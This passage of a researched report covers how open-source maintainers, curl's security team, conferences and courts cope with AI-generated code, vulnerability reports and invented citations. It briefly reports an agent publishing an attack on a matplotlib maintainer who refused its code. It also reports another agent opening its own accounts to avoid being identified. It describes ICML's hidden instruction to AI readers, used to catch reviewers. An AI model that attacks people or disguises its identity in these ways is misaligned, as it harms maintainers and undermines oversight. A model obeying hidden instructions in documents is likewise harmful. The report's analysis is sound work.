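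The first measure counts reviews by anyone, including AI reviewers, which took part in 65% of agents' requests and 49% of people's. The second excludes every request on which an AI also commented, even if a person examined it carefully. Human reviewers took part in agents' and people's requests about equally often. It seems that agents' code did not deter human reviewers, and that AI reviewers were more likely to take part as well.

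However, 25.9% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's requests. Without these, and without commands to other automated tools, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent request and 0.74 per human request. Those counts still include comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Someone may read the code carefully before instructing an agent, so the gap in attention could be smaller than the gap in comments.

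The results also depend heavily on how a review is defined. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the same 33,596 requests, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. Duma and colleagues probably counted more kinds of activity as review.

Neither count includes silent reading, and how long a request stayed open is only weak evidence of it. According to Siddiq and colleagues, the median agent request unrelated to security closed after about seven minutes (0.11 hours). That is long enough to read a small fix, and a developer using Codex may have read the code before opening the request.

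The content of comments is a slightly better clue. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for comments that name existing code outside the submitted change. A reviewer can hardly write such a comment without knowing something about the project. Of 92,042 human comments on agents' requests, 6.5% named such code, though the method misses many such references. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and people's requests in how these comments varied with project size. Most requests have no comments, so these findings do not cover them.

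### AI reviews posted from a maintainer's account

The crewAI project shows how far off a review rate can be when it appears to count human reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* compares 1,059 pull requests by agents with 953 by people, from five projects including crewAI, in the first half of 2025. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' requests and 95% of those by people, so the two groups appear to have received nearly equal attention.

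The agents' 89% includes the AI-written reviews from the crewAI maintainer's account. On 162 requests, those reviews were the only outside comments. If nobody reviewed these requests in some other way, excluding this one account's AI-written reviews lowers the figure to about 74%. AI comments that a maintainer pastes in without a label would be much harder to detect.

Someone other than the author formally approved 35% of agents' pull requests in the five projects and 53% of people's. In crewAI the figures were 31 of 283 and 205 of 284, even though most of the agents' requests there had a comment from a maintainer's account. Approvals were a fairly good sign of a human decision in early 2025, but they are less so now that GitHub lets an AI reviewer give an approval that counts.

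### Merge rates and who does the merging

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 human ones by the same developers in the same 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The median time to merge was similar, at 1.23 hours for Claude Code pull requests and 1.04 hours for human ones, and so was the share of merged pull requests that needed no revision, at 54.9% and 58.5%.

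Matching the developers makes this a good comparison of two ways of working. It also makes the results a poor guide to how projects treat an unfamiliar agent, because these developers submitted Claude Code's work under their own names and many were probably already known to the project. The requests also date from early 2025, in the first months after Claude Code's release.

Merge rates vary much more between agents than between Claude Code and people. Rahman and colleagues averaged each agent's merge rates across types of task and found 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude Code, 55% for Devin and 45% for Copilot. The agents also differ in who decides whether to merge their code, so Codex's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that it wrote the best code.

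*Merged, Not Measured* checked who merged agents' pull requests, using 1,262 that aimed to make software faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests from the account of the developer who runs them, and that developer merged 81%, 95% and 84% of the accepted requests, respectively. Copilot and Devin open requests from bot accounts, and someone other than the bot made every merge for which the record names a person. A high merge rate for Codex therefore partly means that developers accept work they asked for themselves.

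Of 306 merges that developers made of their own agents' work, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of those 209 contained no text written by a human. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store some frequency data so the software wouldn't have to recompute it. But the code compares a stored value with the current audio without ever setting that value, so the software still recomputes everything for decoded audio.

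The same difference in permissions explains much of the gap in the five projects, where maintainers merged 41% of agents' requests and 80% of people's. Once someone else had approved a request, the rates were almost identical, at 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without such an approval, 61% of people's requests were still merged, mostly by the people who wrote them, compared with 12% of agents' requests. Nearly all the agents' requests in these projects came from Devin, which had to wait for a person to act. Someone other than the author merged 39% of agents' requests and 35% of people's.

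### Why a refusal says little about the code

A refused request may contain bad code, but maintainers close requests for many other reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied 9,799 closed agent requests to projects with at least 500 stars. They read 353 of the refused ones closely, with two people classifying each, and found:

- 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work.
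- 110 (31.2%) closed for reasons of workflow, such as a duplicate, a newer change or inactivity.
- 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason.

At least 35.7% of refusals of agents' code were clearly due to bad code, but some refusals have no visible reason. The share is 53% if those are excluded, and would be 69% if they were all due to bad code. It also varies by agent, at 47.8% for Codex and 24.2% for Devin.

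Peralta and colleagues describe all 9,799 requests as human-reviewed, which overstates the evidence. They removed requests that only bots had reviewed, but some of the requests they kept had closed without any comment. Duma and colleagues found a human reviewer on only 5,350 of the full set of 33,596 agent requests. Many of the "refusals" may therefore involve no recorded human judgment.

Some pull requests counted as refused were certainly not rejected by a reviewer. Devin closes its own requests after seven days without activity, and GitHub records these like any other closure without a merge. *Merged, Not Measured* found 37 of these automatic closures among 480 refused performance fixes, and 26 of the 37 had no human text in the discussion. In the Claude Code sample, Watanabe and colleagues found that five of 92 refused requests existed only to trigger automated checks, so nobody had meant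 to merge them. Another 59 of the 92 closed without explanation.

In the clearest example, from crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated text in the instructions sent to a model. The request received an AI-written review after two minutes but no approval, and Devin closed it eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

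How often a project has merged agents' code in the past predicts whether it will accept a new submission better than most features of the code do. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of new performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some of these projects had presumably decided how to treat agents before any particular fix arrived.

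The refused code was not necessarily good. The same study re-ran 23 refused fixes that claimed a measured speed-up, and only six came close enough to their claims to count as reproduced. The maintainers may have been right to refuse most of the others, but they seldom recorded having checked, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the refusals.

### Defects that turned up after merging

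Testing merged code is the best way to find out whether maintainers accepted bad code. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged performance fixes by measuring the software before and after each one at three workload sizes. Eighteen improved performance, another three improved it by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down.

The changes in behaviour are more worrying than a disappointing speed-up, which does little harm. The researchers generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the software behaved differently in a way the description did not mention. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs within its normal use. One fix affected a rate limiter, which blocks users who send too many requests. After the change, a blocked user could get through when more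 than 1,024 users were active. An attacker could exploit this, though nobody suggests that the agent intended it.

The tests that came with the fixes would have been little help to a reviewer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed on the old code too, so they could not show that the fix had achieved anything. In four cases, the tests failed on the code that the maintainer had merged.

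The researchers chose these 30 fixes because they could build and run them in isolation, so the sample was not random and favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear. They also had no matching set of human fixes, and people's code has similar problems. An earlier study by Chen and Shang, which *Merged, Not Measured* cites, found at least one significant slowdown in 19.6% of the changes to Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. The results establish that merged agent code can contain serious unnoticed faults, but not that it contains more of them than human code.

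How often projects later reverse their agents' changes is still unknown, and AIDev is not well suited to measuring it. Only 16 of the 33,596 requests are labelled as reversals. Agents proposed these reversals, which may undo anyone's work. If a maintainer undoes an agent's change by hand, the agent's original request still counts as merged. A low reversal rate would be hard to interpret in any case, because faults that nobody has found don't lead to reversals. Finding some of the faults in the 30 tested fixes required specially generated tests.

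### Security work and the missing attackers

Maintainers appear to treat security-related pull requests differently. Siddiq and colleagues searched AIDev for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed 1,293 pull requests whose main purpose was to reduce a security risk. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed security requests and 77.3% of the other closed requests. The median time to close was 3.92 hours for security requests and about seven minutes for the others.

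Siddiq and colleagues interpret the lower merge rate and longer delays for security pull requests as closer human scrutiny, but most of the difference in merge rates probably comes from the mix of agents. Codex has the highest merge rate and did little security work, while Copilot and Devin have low merge rates and did a lot. If each agent's security requests had been merged as often as its other requests, the overall merge rate for security requests would have been about 64%, close to the actual 61.5%. For Codex and Cursor, security requests did slightly better than other requests. Claude Code had the largest drop, from 73.6% to 58.6%, though on only about 67 security requests. The mix of agents may also explain the longer delays, since developers often merge their own Codex requests within minutes, and time to close includes time when nobody was looking at the request.

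These requests repaired weaknesses or strengthened defences, so their merge rate doesn't measure how well maintainers catch attacks. AIDev has no set of submissions known to be harmful, which would be needed to calculate a false acceptance rate. Nearly all of its requests come from developers who used a commercial agent for ordinary work, often on their own projects. The faults in the merged performance fixes were mistakes, and a reviewer who misses a mistake might still notice a password being sent to a stranger. A reviewer might also catch mistakes but miss an attack, because an attacker can deliberately make harmful code look routine.

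Any attackers in AIDev would be hard to find, because the dataset identifies agents by the bot accounts and signatures that commercial agents leave openly. The agent that targeted myNetwork used accounts it had opened itself, so researchers using these methods would have classed its pull request as human unless it left one of the usual signatures.

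## How open-source projects were overwhelmed by submissions and what they changed

Many of the agents' pull requests in AIDev came from developers who asked for the code and merged it themselves. A stranger's work takes a maintainer longer to review, because the maintainer doesn't know how carefully the sender checked it. During 2025, maintainers of some open-source projects began to run out of time for these reviews. The best-documented case is curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes counts of the security reports that curl receives. A report takes effect when the project confirms the flaw, fixes it and warns users.

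### Why cheap submissions overload a project

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026, describes how newcomers who wanted to contribute once had to join a mailing list, learn the project's habits, format a patch and explain why it mattered. This effort didn't guarantee good work, but it kept out people with little interest in the project, without anyone having to write or enforce a rule. Pull requests made contributing easier, and AI then removed most of the remaining effort. According to GitHub, reviewing contributions has not become easier.

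Money made the problem worse at curl, which ran a bounty programme that paid people for reporting security flaws. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the programme had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each. Only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine, so the expected payout was about $55 per report. That is good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot, though not for two days of reading code. Even a report with a 1% chance of being genuine had an expected payout of $11.

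Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Stenberg counted eight reports in one week, and some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

Rejecting a bad report can take as long as accepting a good one. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes a December 2023 report of a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times within 19 minutes and found nothing wrong, then questioned the sender until the afternoon and closed the report. He had dismissed an earlier false report much faster because its sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot.

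*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example from Contrast Security, which sells software-security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000 in labour. The company benefits from making manual review look expensive, but even at 15 minutes per finding, the review would cost about 200 times as much as the scan.

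### curl's reports up to the end of the bounty

The figures below come from the 2024 post on the false buffer overflow, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 28 November 2025, and his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| 2024 | 86 | Almost 13% |
| 2025, to 28 November | 140 | Below 6% |
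| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| First batch from Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

curl's team had to read about eight reports to find one vulnerability in 2024, and more than sixteen in 2025. Stenberg classed 28 of the 2025 reports as "AI slop" (worthless AI output), compared with six the year before. Those 28 can't account for the whole drop in the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, which would still have been below 8% without them. He suspects that many of the other bad reports also relied on AI, but that their submitters hid it better.

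curl tried several rules before giving up the bounty. LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, reports that a new form required people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Some people suggested a fee, refundable for a proper report, but Stenberg thought this hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, had a way to collect one.

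In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the programme would stop on 31 January. The worst reports nearly disappeared that spring, but the total number of reports rose, even though curl no longer paid for them.

Dropping the reward at curl probably did little to improve the quality of reports either. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the improvement mainly to better AI tools and says that countless other projects saw the same change. Dropping the reward may have discouraged some careless senders at curl, but it can't explain better reports elsewhere.

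### Whether the reports are now good

By October 2026, made-up reports had practically gone, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). He found the new problem, a high volume of accurate reports, much harder. In the spring, he had said that more than one submission was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. His newsletter of 24 October 2026 said that about ten had arrived each day for several days that month.

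Many of these reports led to published vulnerabilities, each of which gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. Stenberg, in his newsletter of 18 September 2026, reported that curl had published 45 CVEs that year, and he added 24 more in his newsletter of 16 October. In his 5 December newsletter, he reported that another 19 were due with that month's release, which would bring the year's total to 88. In the first eleven months of 2025, at most eight of the reports sent through HackerOne had proved valid.

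AI tools found real problems in curl even when the slop was at its worst. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 17 October 2025 that the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI scanning tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15%. The people behind the tools worked with the project on the results, whereas many bounty hunters just pasted in chatbot output.

The reports of late 2026 are "good" in a limited sense. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 findings labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In total, 41 findings identified real bugs, but the scanner overstated the importance of 36 of them.

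Reports from other senders seem to have been less accurate. About 43% of those earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and 15–16% of those in spring were confirmed as vulnerabilities. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that about two in five reports were duplicates or identified neither a bug nor a vulnerability. In the week covered by Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November 2026, the team received eight reports and confirmed none as a vulnerability.

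curl's main burden in late 2026 is therefore true reports of minor problems. Many involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Each can still take hours or days to assess, and Stenberg notes that better reports take longer. The team can't simply ignore the minor ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that if curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will issue it. curl has instead raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which also makes the November share hard to compare with earlier ones.

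Pull requests have not improved as much as security reports. In October, Stenberg described a steep rise in code written partly by AI, which varied in quality and came with long generated explanations. He suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had made.

Other projects have had similar experiences with security reports, though the evidence is thin. Stenberg polled people on Mastodon in April and listed 27 other projects that confirmed the trend, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific. People with the problem had more reason to answer, and he did not say how many saw no such trend.

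### Godot, matplotlib and the strain of refusing

In February 2026, maintainers of Godot, an open-source game engine, described a flood of bad code. Game developer Adriaan de Jongh, quoted by Kotaku, complained of undisclosed AI pull requests with senseless changes and long descriptions, submitted by people who did not understand their own work. Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, replied that the submissions were "draining and demoralizing".

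According to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*, Verschelde said the team had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request, several times a day. Honest newcomers therefore face suspicion too. PCGamesN's *A recent rise in "AI slop" code submissions is "draining and demoralizing"* adds that Godot takes pride in letting any user contribute. Verschelde's account shows the strain on the team, but he didn't say how many bad submissions it received. The only solution he could see was money to pay more maintainers.

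Maintainers who refuse an agent's code can also face personal attacks. In the same month, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, refused an agent's code, and the agent published an attack on the maintainer. The refusal kept the code out, but a project's admission rules can't stop an agent from publishing elsewhere. A volunteer who expects a public attack may hesitate to refuse the next submission, or find it easier to accept.

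### What projects changed

Admission rules differ mainly in whether they filter by content, by identity or by volume. That choice largely determines whom they shut out.

| Response | What it filters | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Nothing directly; it helps reviewers decide how to read the content | Nobody, unless maintainers hold the admission against the sender |
| Ghostty's limits | Content at first, then identity | People who can't explain their code, and newcomers without an invitation |
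| Vouching | Identity | Newcomers whom no trusted maintainer knows |
| tldraw's closure | Identity | All outside contributors |
| GitHub's pull request controls | Identity, or everything if the project turns pull requests off | Anyone who is not already a collaborator |
| curl's cap on open pull requests | Volume | Nobody completely, but productive contributors have to wait |
| AI triage | Content | People whose good work the AI misjudges |

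Policies on AI contributions are still unusual. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 that had one. Of those 118, 78% allow AI and 22% discourage it. Some 51% require disclosure and 74% require a human to oversee the work, which is only 6% and 9% of all 1,000 projects. The search looked mainly at contribution guidelines and files with standard names, so it may have missed policies elsewhere.

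curl's experience suggests that people disclose AI use only if it costs them nothing. Some projects have noticed. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, promises no penalty, and Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, offers "expedited processing" to agents that identify themselves in the title. Neither offer necessarily attracts honest answers. Hora and Robbes also found vague wording, such as a duty to disclose "significant" use, which leaves the decision to the contributor.

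A rule requiring human oversight has a similar weakness, because maintainers can't see whether anyone oversaw the work. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain problems briefly in their own "human voice". Maintainers can at least check whether a message is short and clear, though an agent can write such a message too.

**Invitations and vouching.** Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, requires contributors to name any AI tool they used, say how much it did, and be able to explain the code without AI help. In February, GitHub reported that Ghostty was also moving toward invitations, with a discussion required before anyone submits code. Discussing an idea first could save a maintainer from reading a long change that the project never wanted. Discussion is less effective against an attacker, since the agent in the myNetwork case argued for its code for hours.

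Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch makes the identity check explicit by requiring a trusted maintainer to vouch for contributors before they can take part. The myNetwork agent's second account could not have helped it get past Vouch, because endorsements from unknown accounts don't count. A stolen maintainer account would still help. GitHub calls Vouch experimental and gives no results. Vouch is most likely to wrongly refuse a competent contributor who has one useful fix but knows no one in the project.

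tldraw, a drawing tool for web applications, closed its code to outside contributions. This is bound to reduce the number of outside pull requests that maintainers must read, so the reduction isn't evidence that the rule is wise. It matters more how many good fixes the project loses, which a closed project can't easily count.

In February, GitHub announced that projects can now restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off. Projects could already limit user activity temporarily. The company was also considering a rule that each pull request must link to an existing issue. GitHub sells a coding agent and an AI reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in both more AI code and tools for handling it. In the announcement, it gave no evidence on whether the controls reduce bad submissions, and it acknowledged that restrictions can hurt honest first-time contributors most.

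In October 2026, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg wanted contributors to finish each change properly before sending more. Six weeks later, curl was still attracting record numbers of new authors, so the cap does not seem to have driven newcomers away. Stenberg has not said whether the quality improved.

curl had also stopped taking vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says that only one arrived anyway, at his private email address, and he ignored it. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected work, and no emergency occurred. Like the temporary closure of RubyGems sign-ups, the pause gave people time to recover without removing the cause. By mid-September, curl had 20 vulnerabilities waiting for publication. When the pause ended, Stenberg could not rule out that attackers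 had benefited from it, though he thought it unlikely.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity security reports in public. The change doesn't filter out any reports, and Stenberg concedes that each one takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share that work. Attackers can read about a publicly reported flaw before users have the fix, so serious reports stay private. Curl had received more than 50 public reports by the time of his 14 November 2026 newsletter. A week later he wrote that newcomers were finding more ways to help and that reclassifying a report as an ordinary bug had become much easier.

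**AI triage.** GitHub was considering tools that would compare submissions with a project's guidelines and suggest which to read first. curl's results with AI scanners give some reason for caution. Anthropic's scanner had already listed 23 ordinary bugs separately from 45 supposed vulnerabilities, but the curl team decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one.

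A model given curl's own severity rules might be better at sorting the queue than at searching for flaws. It could also help spot duplicates, which have become common because many people run the same tools on the same code. But if maintainers never look at the submissions the AI puts last, any valid ones among them will be rejected without anyone noticing.

### The case for restriction and the case for staying open

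The case for restriction is that maintainers have limited time, and without an admission rule, the people who submit the most material decide how it is spent. During the July pause, curl's team could finally review features it wanted but had put aside to handle security reports. Overload also causes errors. In slides for a talk, Stenberg lists the risk of rejecting real reports, along with harm to maintainers' sleep and mental health. Maintainers of an open project who are too tired to read carefully may reject good work less predictably than a closed project would.

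The strongest argument for staying open to AI-assisted work is that it can find serious flaws. Stenberg says that Anthropic found and reported curl's recent high-severity vulnerability. Such flaws are rare in curl, and as of spring 2026 the project had not published one since October 2023. If curl had banned AI reports, the flaw would have remained for someone else to find, and attackers can use the same tools.

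A small volunteer project can't necessarily copy curl, whose lead developer works on it full time and has paying customers. If nobody has time to read submissions, closing them for a while is more honest than leaving them unanswered. If maintainers have some time, limiting the number of open pull requests per person seems a better first step than restricting who can submit. A newcomer with one good fix could still submit it under a limit of two, but not under a collaborators-only rule.

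curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026 by late November, more than in any previous year, and Stenberg says that many had help from AI. Only fourteen people had ten or more commits merged that year, and five of them were newcomers.

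## Checks before publication and on court filings

Editors and judges are as short of reading time as curl's maintainers, but they should be able to catch invented references easily. AI systems sometimes cite papers or court decisions that don't exist, and anyone can check a citation by looking it up, without understanding the argument around it. Most invented references probably come from careless authors rather than attackers, and a single one may do little harm. They make a good test case because the check is quick and the answer is usually clear, so missing one is some evidence that the acceptor didn't look carefully.

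### Invented references in accepted papers

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, ran its reference checker on 4,841 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references that the software could not find and people at the company then confirmed were invented. They give the number of affected papers as 53 in one place and 51 in another, about 1% of those scanned.

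According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), three to five expert reviewers had read each of these 53 papers, which makes at least 159 readings in total. Some of the invented references should have been easy to spot, because they listed authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". One paper had at least 13 invented references. However, authors can revise a paper after acceptance, so the reviewers may never have seen some of these references.

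In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of NAACL, ACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Their software extracted 741,656 references, selected those that appeared to cite the field's own archive or arXiv, the main site where researchers post papers before peer review, and then searched for the titles. In 2,950 papers, at least one cited title had no close match, and the researchers examined those papers by hand.

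Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, 154 of 4,167 papers (3.7%) had one. The NeurIPS and EMNLP counts can't be used to compare how careful the reviewers were, because both are minimums. GPTZero published 100 of the hundreds of invented references it said it had found, and Sakai and colleagues skipped references to most other publishers.

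The table shows what would have happened to the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined if a conference had let the software decide by itself, under each of four possible rules.

| Refuse a paper if it has | Papers refused | Refused with a confirmed invention | Refused without one | Share of the 295 affected papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unmatched reference | 2,950 | 295 | 2,655 | 100% |
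| Two or more | 694 | 172 | 522 | 58% |
| Three or more | 168 | 96 | 72 | 33% |
| Four or more | 77 | 59 | 18 | 20% |

The strictest rule would be wrong nine times out of ten, mostly because the software misread a reference or the databases lacked the work, while the most lenient would miss four fifths of the affected papers. Having a person check the flagged references can avoid most of this trade-off, and checking 2,950 papers is far less work than checking 17,842.

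During final checks on papers accepted for ACL 2026, software flagged suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed which ones did not exist. ACL refused more than 100 papers as a result, though the organisers later decided that their authors could resubmit through the normal process. Reviewers had already caught many others during peer review. The software check came late partly because submissions are anonymous during review, and by then reviewers had spent time on papers that a search could have stopped on the first day.

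The problem also occurs outside AI conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At SIGCSE TS, one of the conferences it covers, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

### How many get past moderators and journals

The largest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many references they could not trace in papers from before AI writing tools became common, and treated the later increase as invented. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. This method can estimate totals, but it can't show that a particular reference is fake.

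arXiv also gave them 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were evidently turning away some of the worst work, even though they don't systematically check references. Still, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. Journals did no better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into print and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

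Most papers with invented references have only a few among many real ones. If one reference in a list of 40 is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. Checking all 40 at a minute each takes 40 minutes, which few unpaid reviewers will spend on a bibliography. Software can do a first check of the whole list in far less time.

A quick search can also mislead a reviewer into thinking that a cited paper exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works themselves, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist. Opening the paper is safer than relying on its search entry.

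### Refusals, bans and endorsements

*Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes a dispute among computer scientists over whether a conference should retract a paper with one invented reference or let the authors correct it. Supporters of retraction argue that an author who never opened one source may not have checked the results either, while opponents argue that the findings may not depend on that reference. Sakai and colleagues add that authors can pick up a fake reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot, and they advise against immediate penalties. ACL refuses the paper but lets the authors resubmit, which seems reasonable for a single fake, though thirteen in one paper would be harder to excuse.

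arXiv has gone further. Its moderators screen papers without peer review, so it relies heavily on admission rules. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, arXiv also requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author.

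The endorsement rule at least targets the right group, newcomers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, according to Zhao and colleagues. But an endorser vouches for a person and does not have to read the reference list. Like Vouch in open-source software, the rule is hardest on competent newcomers who know nobody in the field.

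In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, every listed author loses the right to submit for a year, and afterwards arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable venue has accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as setting the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the AI, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

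Penalising every author gives each of them a reason to check the others' work. That might help, since Zhao and colleagues found fewer invented references in papers by larger teams, although such teams may differ in other ways. But someone who contributed one experiment can also be penalised for a year because a colleague was careless with the bibliography.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts supported the ban but doubted whether arXiv could police it at scale. Their doubt is reasonable, given how many fakes passed arXiv's moderators in 2025. A severe penalty may deter few people if arXiv rarely finds the offence. It is not yet known whether the ban has worked, because the audit by Zhao and colleagues ends before the ban took effect.

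### Rules about who wrote the paper or the review

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers required people to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to enforce this rule. NeurIPS (2026) reports that they refused 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) and asked for evidence of compliance for another 123.

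To guard against false accusations, the chairs ran the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT's release. It flagged less than half of the text in every paper. But the 2026 results depended heavily on the length of the passages Pangram judged. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions got the maximum AI score, compared with 2.16% when passages were about 100 words. The chairs also tested how the detector distinguishes copy-editing from rewriting, but with only ten text samples.

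Even a perfect detector would show only whether an AI wrote the text, not whether the references are real, so a sound paper drafted by an AI would fail and a careless one written by a person would pass. The chairs argue that reviewers can't tell whether an author has verified AI-written text, so the author should have to prove it. Authors who appealed had to supply a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI's edits. Like Ghostty's rule that contributors must explain their code, this saves work for whoever accepts the submission but disadvantages some honest people.

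Reviewers use AI too. In 2026, ICML, another major AI conference, let reviewers state whether they were willing to work without it, and assigned some of them to a group that could not use it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tested whether that group followed the rule. They put an instruction in each paper, hidden from human readers, that told an AI to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer working without AI was extremely unlikely to use both.

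This check caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person then read each one in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. ICML put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. In tests, most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The true number of violations is probably much higher, though, because the check only catches reviewers who give the paper to an AI and paste its answer, and people knew about it for most of the review period.

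ICML removed the reviews that broke its no-AI rule and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the offending reviewers. It did not judge the quality of the reviews or the papers, so some good research was presumably rejected. The organisers decided that an enforceable promise was worth losing that research. Their decision is defensible for reviewers who had chosen or accepted the rule, but less obviously fair to their co-authors.

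ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that the conference may give a list of people who broke its rules to other conferences and journals that ask for it. This would make it harder for a refused author to try the same thing elsewhere, but it would also spread any mistake in the list.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, runs a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 entries on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, he normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged.

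The database therefore omits any fake that no judge wrote about. Charlotin also has better access to decisions in the United States than elsewhere. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries among the 2,184 in the database in October. Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

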